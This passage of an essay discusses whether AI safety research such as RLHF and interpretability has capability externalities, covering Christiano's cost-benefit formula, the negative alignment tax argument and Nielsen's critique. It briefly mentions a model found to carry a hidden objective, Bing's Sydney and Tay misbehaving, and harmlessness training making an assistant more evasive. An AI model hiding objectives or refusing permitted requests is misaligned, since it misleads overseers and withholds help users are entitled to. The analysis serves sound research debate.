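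### RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability in hindsight

The tests often give conflicting results for the three main cases. The table shows the result each test would probably have given if researchers had used it when the work was new.

| Work | Checklist | Capability before and after | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Flagged | Mostly passed | Flagged, but only with later data |
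| Scaling laws | Flagged | Nothing to compare | No safety benchmark |
| Induction heads | Probably passed | Passed | No safety benchmark |

RLHF would have failed the checklist from the start. The 2017 experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, both standard subjects for capabilities research, and later ones aimed to make models better at summarising and following instructions. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2019 that the work was important for capability as well as safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika used RLHF as an example of a capabilities externality in 2022. They suggested training models on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of on people's preferences about tasks like summarising and writing code.

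InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, and RLHF made little difference to the standard test scores of OpenAI's later models. Someone who followed the advice to report accuracy beside safety could therefore have concluded that RLHF had no capability externality, or even a negative one. But RLHF made people like the answers more, which was the change that mattered commercially.

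The correlation test flags RLHF because Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure what people prefer, and more capable models tend to score higher on both. However, neither benchmark existed in 2022, and the evidence available then suggested that people's preferences didn't simply follow capability. Raters preferred an InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. The 2024 correlations come from chat models that had already been fine-tuned, so they mainly show that stronger base models make better chatbots and can't show how much RLHF added.

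The scaling laws paper would have been the easiest to flag, because the researchers measured only "scalability", "efficiency" and "general prediction", all of which the checklist counts as general goals. But a before-and-after test would have found no externality, because the experiments produced no model stronger than those OpenAI already had. The effect on capabilities came from what people did with the results. The supposed safety benefit, better forecasts of AI progress, would not have appeared in a safety score either.

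Interpretability would have had the best results. Hendrycks and Mazeika list transparency as a safety problem of high importance, and *Safetywashing* leaves it out because the field had no well-established benchmarks. The induction heads study changed no models, and its team could hardly have foreseen H3 when answering the checklist. After H3 appeared, a supporter of avoiding externalities still called interpretability reliably beneficial and could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from it. Another participant in the discussion cited H3 as a warning sign.

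The checklist would have caught the two cases that people now argue about most, mainly because of how the researchers described their own work. The numerical tests would have missed most of what happened, because model scores don't measure sales, investment or other people's ideas. None of the tests could have established how soon others would have done the same work, so a flag alone could not show that a project should stop.

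### How much safety is a small delay worth?

Christiano thinks that avoiding every safety project with a capability externality would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. In an exchange after ChatGPT's release, he proposed to judge a project by a simple sum:

Value of a project = safety progress − X × speed-up of AI

X is the number of units of safety progress that one unit of speed-up cancels out. He would rather have a project that produces ten units of safety progress and one unit of speed-up than a project that produces one unit of safety progress and no speed-up. The first project's net value is 10 − X and the second's is 1, so the first is better whenever X is less than 9. A researcher who looks only at the ratio of safety progress to speed-up would choose the second, since its ratio is infinite.

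He also guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent, or at most about five weeks over ten years. He thought that even an extra 10 percent of researchers working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3 percent, partly because computing power matters so much.

Christiano's opponent, a supporter of the Hendrycks and Mazeika approach, accepted that the balance is what ultimately matters but didn't trust researchers to calculate it, because they work under commercial pressure and can easily persuade themselves that an exciting project will also help safety. He wanted them to aim for minimal externalities as a working rule, even if that sometimes excludes a good project. Christiano replied that he had seen no reasonable estimates, even rough ones, that supported so much emphasis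 on externalities.

They also meant different things by "capabilities". The opponent said that research on honesty and most research on resisting attacks had no externalities, because it did not make models generally more intelligent. Christiano answered that confident false statements and unreliable behaviour were among the main obstacles to selling AI, so any real progress on them would be worth a lot of money. His opponent agreed that safety has commercial value but thought the effect was very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He added that if every slight speed-up were unacceptable, people would have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, since that attracts investment too.

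Christiano was stricter about deliberate capability gains. He was more sympathetic to the view that safety researchers should not build larger models sooner in order to study them, because they can do the easy research on those models just as well later. He thought any speedup of AI by safety-minded people came almost entirely from training GPT-3, which was meant to be a big advance rather than a side effect. Distinguishing deliberate gains from side effects is more useful than banning all externalities. It would have counted against scaling up GPT-3, left most interpretability research alone, and required an actual estimate of RLHF's externalities.

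### Safety that developers want to adopt

Some researchers go further and look for safety methods that make AI more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 forum post, assumes that competition will lead to ever more powerful AI whatever safety researchers do. It argues that only the most careful companies will then use a safety method that reduces performance, while even companies that don't care about safety will adopt one that improves it, as it says they did with RLHF. Ideally, a technique would remove the danger and be so useful that nobody could compete without it.

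The post reports that in a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70 percent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had overestimated their colleagues' hostility to such work. Strict avoidance is therefore a minority view among these researchers, but they were judging a rule that would restrict their own work.

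The evidence that such methods exist is mixed. The post cites a 2022 finding by Anthropic that RLHF made large models more capable but made those with fewer than about 10 billion weights less capable. Its other main example is OpenAI's o1, which it presents as proof that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and capability. However, OpenAI has not disclosed whether it trained o1 that way.

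One commenter objected that in RLHF, raters reward both helpful answers and refusals. Refusals make the model less useful to anyone who wanted the refused answer, so a company could keep the training for helpfulness and drop the rest. Anthropic's early experience supports this, since training its assistant to be harmless made it more evasive. Every company's use of RLHF therefore doesn't show that every company will adopt its safety benefits.

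Another commenter pointed out that "alignment tax" can refer to the average effect of alignment work on usefulness, or to the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. The average effect can be positive while the extra difficulty remains large. RLHF may be an example: it has made today's assistants better products, but Christiano himself expects it to break down in much stronger systems. The post's authors agreed that the two are different and said they were not celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. Their argument is strongest for methods whose safety benefit can't be removed without losing the performance gain, but they had no established example of such a method.

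### Making AI acceptable

Michael Nielsen sees the popularity of such methods as the problem. He argues that practical alignment work greatly speeds up AI because it makes systems more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He thinks AI would still be a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted offensive messages within hours of its 2016 release. He compares alignment to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so there would be no nuclear threat without those mechanisms.

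Nielsen describes a dilemma for people who take the danger seriously. Practical work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but it may also hasten a disaster while barely improving the chance of avoiding one. He doesn't conclude that everyone should stop such work. He respects Christiano's essay on RLHF but thinks it only partly addresses the dilemma.

The bomb comparison probably overstates how much depends on safety researchers, since companies would have looked for at least a crude fix without them. Bad behaviour doesn't always keep a product off the market either. Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot online after the Sydney episode, although ChatGPT had already shown how large the market was. Nielsen's argument is more convincing about timing, because a better method lets a cautious company release its product sooner.

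The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* criticises the same methods for doing too little about the long-term danger. It describes RLHF and training on AI feedback as "almost exactly tailored to build better products" and compares them to focus groups. It argues that they make a chatbot sound good without changing the abilities that originally worried people. If so, such work could have the downsides Nielsen describes and few of the benefits Christiano hopes for. But the essay doesn't call for an end to alignment research, and it accepts that the methods may help with some concrete harms.

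A few critics think much technical safety work does more harm than good. One of them, who wanted a careers service to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that safety teams there can't keep up with the growth of the models. Meanwhile, he said, they help the companies recruit idealistic engineers and resist stricter regulation. He would rather the companies were openly reckless, so the public could see what they were doing. Someone replied that safety staff learn what is going on inside, influence colleagues through everyday contact, and can report wrongdoing, which outsiders can't. The critic agreed that this could justify the jobs if employees spoke out, but he saw little sign that they did.

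Others reach a similar conclusion from the risk of misuse, since an obedient AI also obeys people with bad intentions.

These arguments apply much better to some kinds of safety work than to others. Training that makes a chatbot polite can reassure customers even if it doesn't remove any serious danger. But an audit that finds a hidden objective in a model gives the company a reason to delay the release and gives regulators evidence they can cite. Someone who thinks technical safety work mainly makes AI acceptable should therefore worry least about research that can turn up bad news, as long as the researchers are free to publish it.
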